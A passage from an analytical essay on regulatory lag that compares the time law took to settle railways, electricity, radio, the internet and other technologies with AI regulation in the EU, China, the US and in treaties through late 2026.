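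Another problem is that the average age of finished rules can rise even when agencies are working faster than usual, because finishing a ten-year-old rule raises the average. In 2016, Barack Obama's last full year as president, agencies had good reason to complete old proposals before a new president could drop them. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking*, a 2017 *Journal of Politics* analysis of more than 11,000 rules, supports this explanation. It finds that agencies hurry when the political climate suits them and otherwise wait for it to improve.

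Agencies can also move fast when the law lets them skip steps. They quickly issued 55 rules in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. For 41 of these, they relied on a "good cause" exception to the usual procedure.

On balance, routine rules probably take longer than they did before the mid-1970s, and major rules may too. But the difference between 2.4 and 3.8 years is small compared with a settlement lag of 50 years, and ossification, even if real, affects only the last part of that lag.

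### How long European laws and treaties take

The European Union's main legislative procedure starts when the European Commission proposes a law and ends when both the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, agree on the text. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) examines 2,139 laws and proposals from 1999 to 2024 and reports an average duration of 639 days, or 21 months.

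The pace of EU lawmaking has hardly changed in the past decade. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), laws that passed at first reading took 18 months on average in the 2014–19 parliamentary term and 17 months in 2019–24. Those that needed a second reading took 39 months in both terms. Most laws now pass at first reading because negotiators from the institutions settle the text in meetings beforehand. The share was 89 per cent in 2014–19 and 86 per cent in 2019–24 (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Adoption of OLP acts*, 2025).

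These averages leave out proposals that are still stuck. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* mentions a directive on women on company boards that the Council blocked for ten years. That delay did not raise any average until the directive passed. Schulz and Koenig (2000) criticised an earlier study for the same omission.

Treaties between European Union members have become slower to take effect. The two founding treaties, which six states signed in 1951 and 1957, came into force after 15 and 9 months. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 took 21 months with 12 members, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 took almost 24 with 27. Every member has to ratify, so each new member adds a parliamentary vote, and sometimes a referendum or a court case, that can delay the treaty for everyone. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it only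 in a second vote. A proposed constitution never took effect, because French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005.

### From disaster to law

A focusing event is a disaster or scandal that puts a known danger at the top of the political agenda. If institutions had become much faster, the time from such an event to a law should have fallen. The table gives four well-known examples and counts the years of use from Fulton's first steamboat service (1807), the Liverpool and Manchester Railway (1830), Marconi's service to ships (1900) and the American rules that let electronic trading systems register as stock exchanges (1998).

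| Event | Response | Days from event to response | Years of use before the event | What was ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on the steamboat *Henry Clay*, 28 July 1852 | Steamboat Act | 33 | 45 | A Senate bill in preparation |
| Armagh rail collision, 12 June 1889 | Regulation of Railways Act | 79 | 59 | Measures that inspectors had long recommended |
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, 15 April 1912 | US Radio Act | 120 | 12 | Radio bills and an international convention |
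| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Trading pauses for individual shares | 35 | 12 | Pauses for the whole market, in use since 1988 |

The fastest response is also the oldest, and it came from a legislature that relied on steamboats, trains and the telegraph. In each case, people had done much of the preparation beforehand. Senator John Davis was preparing a steamboat bill before the *Henry Clay* burned, and an engineer, Alfred Guthrie, had surveyed boats on the western rivers. British inspectors had spent years urging railway companies to adopt the equipment that the Board of Trade could require under the Act of 1889. Bills to license radio stations were before Congress when the *Titanic* sank, and 12 days earlier the Senate had approved the Berlin convention of 1906.

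In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a trial rule that the exchanges had drafted. The rule paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. After the crash of October 1987, regulators and exchanges had taken about a year to introduce market-wide trading pauses. They did act faster in 2010, but on a temporary measure that had an obvious model. The SEC approved a replacement in May 2012, also as a trial, and did not make it permanent until 2019.

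The days between the triggering event and the response make up less than 3 per cent of the total lag in every row. Most of the lag came before the event, so a legislature that reacted instantly would have shortened it very little.

Hindsight somewhat affects this comparison, because people remember a disaster as the trigger when a law follows it. The first major steamboat explosion was in 1816, 36 years before the *Henry Clay* fire, and there were many others in between. Later disasters did not always bring quick action either. Congress took almost six years after the loss of the *Sultana* in 1865 to pass the steamboat law of 1871. An explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968, and the federal mine safety act followed 13 months later. The table therefore shows that a fast reaction was possible in 1852, but it does not show that fast reactions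 were normal then or are normal now.

### What makes a settlement fast

Lawmakers have more laws to copy than they used to. Walker counted five national associations of state officials before 1900, about 31 by 1930 and at least 86 by 1966. Members learned what other states were doing through the associations' conferences and newsletters. Copying saves time but can lead to mistakes. Of the twenty states that closely followed California's 1931 law on retail prices, ten also copied two serious typing errors. A less obvious mistake is to apply one industry's terms to another industry, where they may not fit, as Parliament did when it gave electric companies much the same terms as tramways.

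Delegation to agencies has also grown. An agency with broad powers can respond to a new use of a technology without a new statute, as the British Post Office did with broadcasting in 1922 and the SEC did in 2010. But as agencies gained power, courts and presidents added checks on how they used it, and these checks used up some of the time that delegation saved. Congress can speed agencies up by setting deadlines. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers American rules from 1997 to 2014, finds that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and faster still when a statute sets a deadline.

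The number of parties who must agree depends partly on the technology, and was far smaller for nuclear energy than for print. At the international level, however, the number has risen. Nine governments met in Berlin in 1903 to discuss radio, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. The research on the European Union reviewed in *Time is of the essence* generally finds that laws take longer when governments disagree more and when the Parliament is involved, and less time when the Council can decide by majority vote.

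A government can act faster by leaving some of these parties out. Between 2020 and 2023, the European Commission made 14 proposals under an emergency provision that lets the Council act without the Parliament. It had used the provision very rarely in the previous decade. This was quick, but members of the Parliament objected to being left out, and the provision cannot support permanent rules. Bressanelli and colleagues find that laws responding to a crisis also pass faster than others under the ordinary procedure, which includes the Parliament.

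Whether an industry wants rules depends mostly on the technology and the problem. Broadcasters and companies that hosted users' posts stood to gain from new rules, while railway companies stood to lose from limits on their rates. There is no obvious reason why industries would want rules more often than they used to.

Technologies also differ in complexity. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (Menon and Mallinson, 2022) reports that public attention speeds up the spread of a law less when the subject is complex, though the result differs between sets of laws. For example, a speed limit for cars is easier to write after a public outcry than a rule on how software may rank what people read.

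State ownership, which made the first American nuclear law quick, was also once common in communications. Many European governments owned their telegraph and telephone networks and could change the rules by instructing their own staff. From the 1980s onwards, most of them sold all or part of these networks. In 1995 the US government handed the main internet traffic to private carriers. To change how a private network operates, a government now has to negotiate with the owners or pass a law that they may challenge in court.

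## Whether the gap has grown even where the interval has shortened

A settlement lag can shorten in years while more technical change occurs during it, if technology speeds up by a larger factor than the law does. Kołacz and Quintavalla (2018), in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, report a similar common view that law responds sooner than it used to, but innovations also arrive much faster.

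The relative lag puts this into numbers. It is the amount of technical change that takes place during a settlement lag:

relative lag = speed of technical change × settlement lag in years

Suppose a settlement used to take 60 years and now takes 30, while technology changes three times as fast. If technology used to change by one unit a year, the relative lag, meaning the amount of change that occurs before a settlement, was 60 units and is now 3 × 30, or 90. The gap has grown by half even though the interval has halved. The general law on contracts, negligence and fraud still applies to a new technology from the first day, before it has a settlement of its own.

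### What counts as speed

Technical change has no natural unit, so calculating a relative lag requires a proxy, such as performance, the size of a network or the share of people who use it. The table shows all three for American railways and the internet. The last column covers online privacy, on which Congress has still not passed a general law.

| Measure of change | Railways, 57 years to the Act of 1887 | Internet, 5 years to Section 230 | Internet, more than 35 years without a privacy law |
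|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, in doublings | 1.4 | 2.5 | about 17 |
| Size of the network, in doublings | nearly 13 | nearly 5 | more than 10 |
| Spread, where 1 is the time from 10 to 90 per cent | 1.0 | 0.2 | more than 1.4 |

The top speed of trains rose from about 30 miles an hour in 1829 to about 80 in the 1880s, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. American track grew from about 23 miles in 1830 to 150,000 in 1887. The internet linked some 376,000 computers at the start of 1991, 9.5 million five years later and 542 million by 2008. Railway track took 55 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent, and internet use among American adults took about 25.

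Measured by performance, the relative lag was larger for the internet than for railways, even with the five-year figure. It was much smaller by the other two measures. The network row also depends heavily on the starting date, because the first railways were so short that more than half of the doublings came in the first decade. If track is counted from 1840, fewer than six doublings remain, and the privacy column exceeds the railway column on every measure. The result therefore depends at least as much on which settlement is chosen as on which measure of speed is used.

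How widely a technology has spread is probably the best of these measures. Kołacz and Quintavalla argue that technical change alone is no reason to change the law, and that the need comes from the social change that follows. There are usually some legal consequences when a product reaches twice as many homes, but there may be none when a chip has twice as many transistors.

Adoption times have fallen, though unevenly. Half of American homes had a telephone 68 years after the first commercial exchange opened in 1878. Electricity took 43 years from 1882, radio 11 years from 1920 and television 13 years from 1941. Half of American adults were online nine years after the web became public. Most of the fall therefore came before 1931; similarly, first responses stopped getting faster after about 1880. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found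 that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, and adopted newer ones sooner.

These figures have the same weaknesses as settlement lags. The start date is a choice, and lists of this kind tend to contain successes. Americans could buy electric dishwashers in the 1920s, but only about half of households had one in 2000. Later products could also use existing infrastructure. Electricity companies had to wire every street, whereas a radio needed only a socket or a battery, and early home internet users dialled in over existing telephone lines. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner after they reach rich ones, but that the difference in how much people use them has grown.

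Imprecise examples add to the impression that technology is changing quickly. Kołacz and Quintavalla write that WhatsApp destroyed the revenue from text messages within one quarter, only a couple of years after text messages were new. But WhatsApp launched in 2009, 17 years after the first text message was sent in 1992.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can adapt, and that the gap is growing. Ogburn's theory of cultural lag did not require the gap to be growing. The law professor Gary Marchant, who edited a book on the pacing problem with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert in 2011, made the fullest case for the claim. He argued that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down.

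Legislatures can deal with only a small share of the issues before them, and often need a crisis before they act. They may then not return to the subject for decades. In 1958, for example, Congress prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, a rule known as the Delaney Clause. Legislators thought such substances were rare, but scientists later found that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts refused to let agencies exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not update the rule until 1996. Agencies have to produce ever more analysis to defend a new rule. Courts are designed to follow precedent and can take years to decide a case. In 2001 the judges in the Microsoft antitrust case complained that they were ruling on conduct from six years earlier, in an industry that had changed greatly since.

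Marchant supports the first half of the claim with data. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years for 250 years. The cost of sequencing DNA fell by a factor of 100,000 in about a decade. Patent applications grew by 4.7 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005, compared with about 2 per cent between 1883 and 1959.

But if the number of journals doubles every 15 years for 250 years, it is growing at a constant rate. It accelerates only when measured by the journals added each year. Measured in doublings, a shorter settlement lag would mean a smaller relative lag. The patent figures do show faster growth, although companies may also file more patents for the same amount of invention. Marchant picked sequencing because it was moving fast.

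The evidence for the second half is much thinner, consisting mainly of cases like the Delaney Clause and statements by more than a dozen experts that law had fallen behind in their own fields. These show that the belief is widespread, but they do not measure whether legislatures are slower than they used to be. Marchant acknowledged disputes over how much rulemaking had slowed. American agencies probably take longer to make rules than they did before the mid-1970s, but laws spread between American states slightly faster than they once did, and the European Union's pace has barely changed in a decade.

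The argument does not depend on law having slowed down. If law keeps a steady pace while adoption becomes twice as fast, the relative lag still doubles. Marchant's best evidence on legislatures also concerns how long an old rule stays in force after it has stopped fitting, which a settlement lag does not measure. He noted that every American environmental statute was past the date by which Congress was supposed to renew it. The Delaney Clause easily passes the 25-year test because it lasted 38 years in its original form, but it was out of date for most of that time.

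### What a single lag leaves out

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) objects to the image of a race between law and technology. The image treats them as two things whose progress can be measured, and the people who use it seldom explain why that makes sense. She asks instead what goes wrong, and finds four kinds of problem.

A new activity may need a law of its own, as railways did, or people may not know how an existing law applies to it. When businesses began using computers, lawyers asked whether stored data counted as writing under the law on wills. A rule may also cover too much or too little because its drafters did not have the new activity in mind. Or it may remain in force after its premise no longer holds, as the Delaney Clause did. These problems can call for different remedies. One court ruling may clear up an uncertainty, but an obsolete statute usually needs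 a legislature to repeal it.

The settlement lag can survive this objection because it only measures the time between two events and can be measured separately for each problem, as with railway brakes and railway rates. The objection is more serious for the relative lag, because multiplying years by speed assumes that each unit of technical change creates about the same need for law. Bennett Moses points out that the electric can opener required no change in the law, whereas in vitro fertilisation created embryos outside the body, which existing law had never had to classify. A relative lag of 90 units instead of 60 therefore means that more technical change has happened without a settlement, but not necessarily that the legal problems are 50% greater.

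Sheila Jasanoff (2007), in *Making Order*, rejects the idea that technology changes first and law follows. She lists "law lag" as one of five stories people tell about law and science, and wants to revise any account that casts technology as "proactive and law as reactive". In her view, law provides the social order within which people decide what a new technology is and what they may do with it. The abstract of the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* likewise calls the idea of law as a follower a profound misrepresentation.

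People also invent legal arrangements. Jasanoff's *Governing innovation* (2009) mentions creative commons licences, which let authors share work on stated terms, and the compulsory licensing of essential medicines. Railway history also supports her point, since Parliament had to authorise each early British line before the company could build it.

Her argument exposes a weakness in the formula, which assumes that law does not affect the speed of change. If law shapes technology from the start, an early law can alter that speed. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 probably slowed the British industry, and Section 230 probably helped websites that host users' posts to grow. An early law that slows a technology can therefore reduce the relative lag to a later settlement even if that settlement comes no sooner.

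But law can shape a technology from the beginning and still leave a particular question open for decades. Jasanoff accepts this. *Governing innovation* concedes that regulation comes in only after "important design choices are already in place", and finds little evidence that democratic processes are keeping up as markets expand. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which she wrote with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha for Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Europe's "right to be forgotten" by search engines emerged only after 20 years of growing internet traffic.

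Talk of lag can also excuse a delay by making it seem inevitable. The essay on CRISPR, a method of editing genes, describes a case in which the delay was partly deliberate. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and recommended rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The rules covered keeping organisms inside the laboratory but not releasing modified crops, which later caused long disputes. The essay argues that, for many American biologists, showing that they could regulate themselves was "a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention". Mills had similarly complained that Ogburn's readers seldom asked which interests were behind a delay.

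### The value of waiting

Other critics accept that law comes later than technology and think it often should. Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), describes a cycle in which people first marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art". Lawmakers who act early cannot know how the technology will develop, so they write fixed rules for questions that are still changing. Established companies help write the rules and can afford to obey them. Dickinson cites a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. He would rely mostly on general law, such as the law against fraud, which applies whatever technology people use.

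In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows from finance the concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator who can act next year holds something similar and gives it up by acting now.

Whether a regulator should wait for more evidence before adopting a rule depends partly on how much harm the technology could do in the meantime. Suppose a rule costs 40, and a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The rule would prevent harm of 100 if the technology is dangerous and nothing if it is safe, so adopting it now is worth 50 − 40, or 10, on average. Suppose also that everyone will know the answer after a year, and that a dangerous technology would do harm of 10 by then. A regulator who waits would adopt the rule only if the technology is dangerous, and would then gain 90 − 40, or 50. The chance of this is one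 half, so waiting is worth 25 on average. If the first-year harm would instead be 60, a later rule could prevent only 40, which equals its cost, so waiting is worth nothing and acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when the first-year harm is 40.

The example assumes that a year of experience settles the question and that the rule will be as easy to adopt next year as it is today. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the argument to AI bills and says little about the second assumption.

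The British Act of 1882 is good evidence for waiting, because Parliament gave local councils control of electricity before anyone knew how large an efficient supply area would be. Ogburn's accident case is evidence against Dickinson's trust in general law. The common law of negligence was general, old and adaptable, yet it left many injured workers with nothing. American steamboats exploded for decades under ordinary liability law before inspectors gained real powers in 1852. General law works best when a victim can identify who did the harm, prove it and afford to sue.

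### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology, such as electric lighting, is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown. This is a reason both to act early and to wait. One of Collingridge's own examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, cities, jobs and habits depended on cars.

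Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the Collingridge dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two ideas lead to different recommendations. If the only problem is that law is slow, the solution is faster law. On Collingridge's account, faster law means deciding with less knowledge, so shortening the lag exchanges one kind of mistake for another. A settlement can come too early as well as too late, and the best time depends on how quickly people learn about the technology's effects compared with how quickly it becomes hard to change.

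Collingridge proposed ways around his dilemma. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small units to a few huge ones, and above all to make choices that they could correct later. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars quote the dilemma far more often than they study these proposals. Laws can be correctable too. Marchant recommends sunset clauses, which make a statute expire unless the legislature renews it. The English Licensing Act of 1662 had one, and press licensing ended in 1695 because the Commons refused to renew the Act. Flexibility can have drawbacks, though. The clause that let British councils buy out electric companies after 21 years was meant to keep public ownership possible, but it probably deterred some investors.

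*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but often manageable. Control is easier when a new technology harms people in a familiar way. Regulators can know what a new engine's exhaust contains without fully understanding the engine, and they already have tools for limiting exhaust. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began cleaning them up, but they did eventually bring the pollution under control. In civil aviation and nuclear power, control succeeded because a small number of expert organisations built several layers of protection into the systems. According to the article, control is likely to be harder where a technology does harm in a new way, where the risk depends on how people respond to it, or where the technology is a broad capability with many uses.

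It also counts a late rule as a success only if the harm builds up gradually and nature can recover. When harm is sudden or irreversible, there may be nothing left to correct, so the case for an early rule, even a crude one, is stronger.

Faster adoption makes the dilemma worse when harm takes a fixed number of years to appear. Manufacturers began selling CFCs in about 1930, but chemists didn't work out that they could damage the ozone layer until 1974. Governments agreed on limits 13 years later, so 44 of the 57 years passed before the danger was known. The lag for leaded petrol was about as long, even though doctors were warning about it in the 1920s. Quicker legislatures could have shortened that lag by decades, but they could have shortened the one for CFCs by at most 13 years. If CFCs had spread twice as fast, chemists might not have understood the danger any sooner, and far more of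 the gas would have been in the air when they did.

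## Where AI stands on the same measures

China issued binding rules on generative AI 222 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By that count, the wait for a first response was one of the shortest for any technology. Counted from the 2012 research breakthrough, the wait was nearly 11 years, slightly longer than for British railways.

### Three starting dates

In September 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its success led most of the field to adopt deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free, was released on 30 November 2022.

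The first two dates resemble the discoveries and generators that came before electric power stations. ChatGPT is the nearest equivalent to Edison's stations, although OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier language model since 2020. Its release also roughly marks the start of mass use, because it had about 100 million users within two months. In the United States, mass use of electricity began more than 40 years after Edison's first stations opened.

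The table gives the years from each start to the date a government issued or signed each rule. The last column covers a treaty that is still not in force.

| Start | China's generative AI rules (July 2023) | EU AI Act (June 2024) | California frontier law (September 2025) | New York frontier law (December 2025) | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 13.2 | more than 14 |
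| Transformer (2017) | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 | more than 9 |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | more than 4 |

The 0.6-year lag may be an overestimate, because China's rules on "deep synthesis" could count as the first response. China's internet regulator finalised these rules, which cover machine-generated text, images and voices, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release.

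The lag before governments first respond to a new technology has shown no trend since electricity, and a short lag for AI would not show that they have become faster. Adding AI with a lag of 0.6 years leaves the rank correlation near zero, at −0.1. Counting from 2012 instead gives AI a lag of 10.8 years and raises the correlation to about 0.5, which would suggest that first responses are getting slower.

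None of these laws can meet the 25-year test yet. The earliest they could meet it is 2048 for China's rules, 2049 for the AI Act and 2050 for the two state laws.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required openness about others, such as chatbots. During negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The Act came into force in August 2024.

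The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules on those models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission could not fine the models' makers.

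The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from the same day. An amendment adopted in mid-2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The Act will therefore take full effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed it.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The Act sets general requirements, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet them. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the bodies were still working on the rest.

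The amendment also eased duties for smaller organisations and, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains, extended the restrictions to non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly gave Brussels more time. That criticism is fair for the high-risk rules, whose substance stayed largely the same. But the new bans apply from December 2026, and the rules on models kept to their timetable.

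### China

Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* describes the measures as China's first binding regulation on generative AI. A draft came out on 11 April 2023. The final text followed three months later and was friendlier to business, according to TAGAlliances' *China's New Measures on Generative AI Services* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They make companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for the content, and require some of them to pass a security assessment.

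The Chinese regulator has since penalised apps, including the video editor Jianying, for breaking labelling rules, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In September 2026 it also published a safety framework that covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

China has been quick partly because it regulates one use at a time. It still has no general AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (November 2026), which reported that the government would speed up work on one. The 2023 rules are officially "interim", so even the regulators did not present them as a lasting settlement.

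### The United States

The first American response came in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, when President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

States then acted, as they had with railways and electricity. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Penalties can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027.

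The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and California's law was still in force in November 2026. The dispute over who may regulate AI resembles the one over state railway rates that the Supreme Court decided in 1886.

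### Treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they need not apply the treaty to national security. It had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that only the European Union had ratified it by October.

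The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states, and then a three-month wait. Even if the four missing ratifications had arrived in early December 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027. It may change little for companies, because the European Union declared that it would apply the treaty to them through the AI Act.

China's legislature ratified an agreement on 6 November 2026 to set up a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Most countries have little part in international AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations report which found that seven rich countries had joined all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

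### The comparison with data protection

The best-known sign that AI law moved unusually fast comes from *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021), which estimated that AI went from general principles to proposed European rules about twice as fast as data protection did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued data protection principles in 1980, and the European Union adopted its directive in 1995. The OECD issued its AI principles in 2019, and the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021.

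By those dates, data protection took 15 years and AI took two, a ratio of more than seven to one. "Twice" seems to allow for the possibility that the OECD was late on data protection and early on AI. But the 15 years end with a law that the European Union had adopted, while the two years end with one that the Commission had only proposed. The table compares the same stages for both, in years from the OECD's principles.

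| Stage | Data protection | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 10 (1990) | 2 (2021) |
| Adoption | 15 (1995) | 5 (2024) |
| Rules apply in full | 18 (1998) | 9 (2028, if there is no further delay) |

AI reached a proposal five times as fast, adoption three times as fast and full effect twice as fast. The estimate of "twice" turned out to be reasonable for the last stage, but partly by luck, because nobody in 2021 knew about the delays.

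The start dates are the weaker part. Percy and colleagues chose the OECD's principles as the starting point for both cases, but the German state of Hesse had already passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed one in 1973. For AI, they mention British principles for robotics from 2011. Sweden's law came 17 years before the 1990 proposal, and the British principles came 10 years before the 2021 proposal, so using these start dates lowers the ratio to below two.

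Part of the remaining difference comes from copying. The AI Act took its fines based on worldwide turnover and its reach over foreign companies from the data protection regulation of 2016, and its use of technical standards from product safety law. In the 1980s European officials had much less to copy. Copying saved time, but it does not show that the European Union can respond quickly to a new kind of problem. It also caused some of the later delay, because product safety law depends on engineers agreeing on standards, and they had not yet done so for AI.

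Percy and colleagues warned that fast regulation might be ineffective and crowd out alternatives such as industry accreditation. Three of the four worked for Playtech, a gambling software company with an interest in such alternatives, but their warning about haste was reasonable.

### Regulatory events before and after ChatGPT

An informal analysis of 2015 to 2025 tried to measure how much ChatGPT accelerated regulation. Its author compiled a list of regulatory events by hand and compared it with a news coverage database and Google search data. The listed events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards.

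This large rise rests on few events. The rates imply about 14 in nearly eight years and about 37 in the next three, so adding or removing a few early ones would change the ratio considerably. Counting events also gives a guideline as much weight as a statute. The statistical tests could not show whether public attention led to regulation or both rose together. ChatGPT changed the content of the AI Act, which was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared.

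The same analysis measured the time from six AI milestones to the first binding rules in four jurisdictions. China took 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5 months after GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023. Both intervals end with the same Chinese rules of August 2023, so the second is shorter only because GPT-4 came out later, and the difference is not evidence of acceleration. The author acknowledged a similar effect with the AI Act. China's median lag was 10.2 months in one version of the calculation and 31 in another, and in most American and British cases binding rules had not yet been made.

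Regulators can also respond faster by using existing law than by waiting for new rules. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country about four months after its release, using powers it already had under the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation. OpenAI restored the service within weeks, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

### Proposals of late 2026

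In late 2026 the main parties were still making incompatible proposals about who should decide and under what law.

In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Without a text, inspectors have nothing to verify, so the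 talks are at an earlier stage than the nuclear negotiations of 1946, when both sides had written plans.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a US law that would require companies building the most advanced models to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

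David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis, because Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than a new competitor and would probably help to shape them. But the waiting period would hold back the leading lab most, and the rules would apply only to frontier labs. Earlier laws with industry support, such as the Radio Act of 1927, still lasted.

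On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The two would start with an agreement among the labs. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures but argued, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs can also improve a model by rewarding it for completing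 tasks, which may raise its abilities without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push labs towards that method.

The choice of metric matters because inspectors need something to measure. The two companies have not agreed on an AI equivalent of the 1852 boiler pressure test.

An agreement among competitors also carries a legal risk. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued in September over the companies' public support for slowing down. A statute would largely avoid this risk, because companies may obey a common rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

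### Whether the rules fit the technology now in use

The rules of 2021 to 2024 cover much of today's AI, but the duties that apply to it are incomplete. The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for different degrees of autonomy, so it covers agents that did not exist when the Commission drafted the Act. The chapter on general-purpose models applies stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. The high-risk rules are the weaker part. A European employer that uses an agent to reject job applicants in December 2026 does not yet have to meet them, though data protection and discrimination law already apply.

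The larger gap in regulation is inside the labs. The AI Act's duties on models generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, and China's 2023 rules exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. This approach made sense when the main risks came from products, but it leaves out much of what happens when a lab uses an unreleased model to do AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin.

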